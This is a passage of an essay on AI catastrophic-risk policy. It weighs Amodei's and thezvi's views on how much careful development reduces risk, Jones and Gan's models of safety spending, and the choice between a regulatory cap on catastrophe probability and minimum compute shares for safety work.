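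In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the danger depends on what developers and governments do. Jones and Gan would agree, since in both models the risk falls as safety work increases. The objection is a stronger challenge to their starting figures, because a 75% risk "at full speed" already includes a guess about how careful developers would be without a new rule.

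People also disagree about how much of the risk careful work can remove. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that carelessness would make things much worse, but doubts that good practice and moderate caution are enough. In Jones's model, thezvi's doubt would mean a smaller $\varphi$ and so less spending on safety. This odd result arises because Jones assumes that AI will be developed whatever happens. Someone who thinks money can't remove most of the danger has a reason to delay or stop development, which Jones's formula leaves out.

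Uncertain probabilities cause more trouble when a law depends on them directly. AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule is a cap on risk, for instance an average of about 1% a month for each of three companies. The project notes that American regulators allow a catastrophic failure on an aircraft only once in a billion flight-hours. Assessors, like insurers, would struggle to tell a 1% risk from a 2% one. Companies would press them for a lower figure, and a hostile government could press them for a higher one.

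Minimum shares of compute avoid this problem, because auditors can count chip-hours without agreeing on the chance of catastrophe. But they don't reward some choices that make AI safer. A developer that had already met its 25% minimum would gain nothing under the rule by switching to a safer but more expensive design. Under a ceiling on risk, it could be allowed to move faster if it made the same switch.
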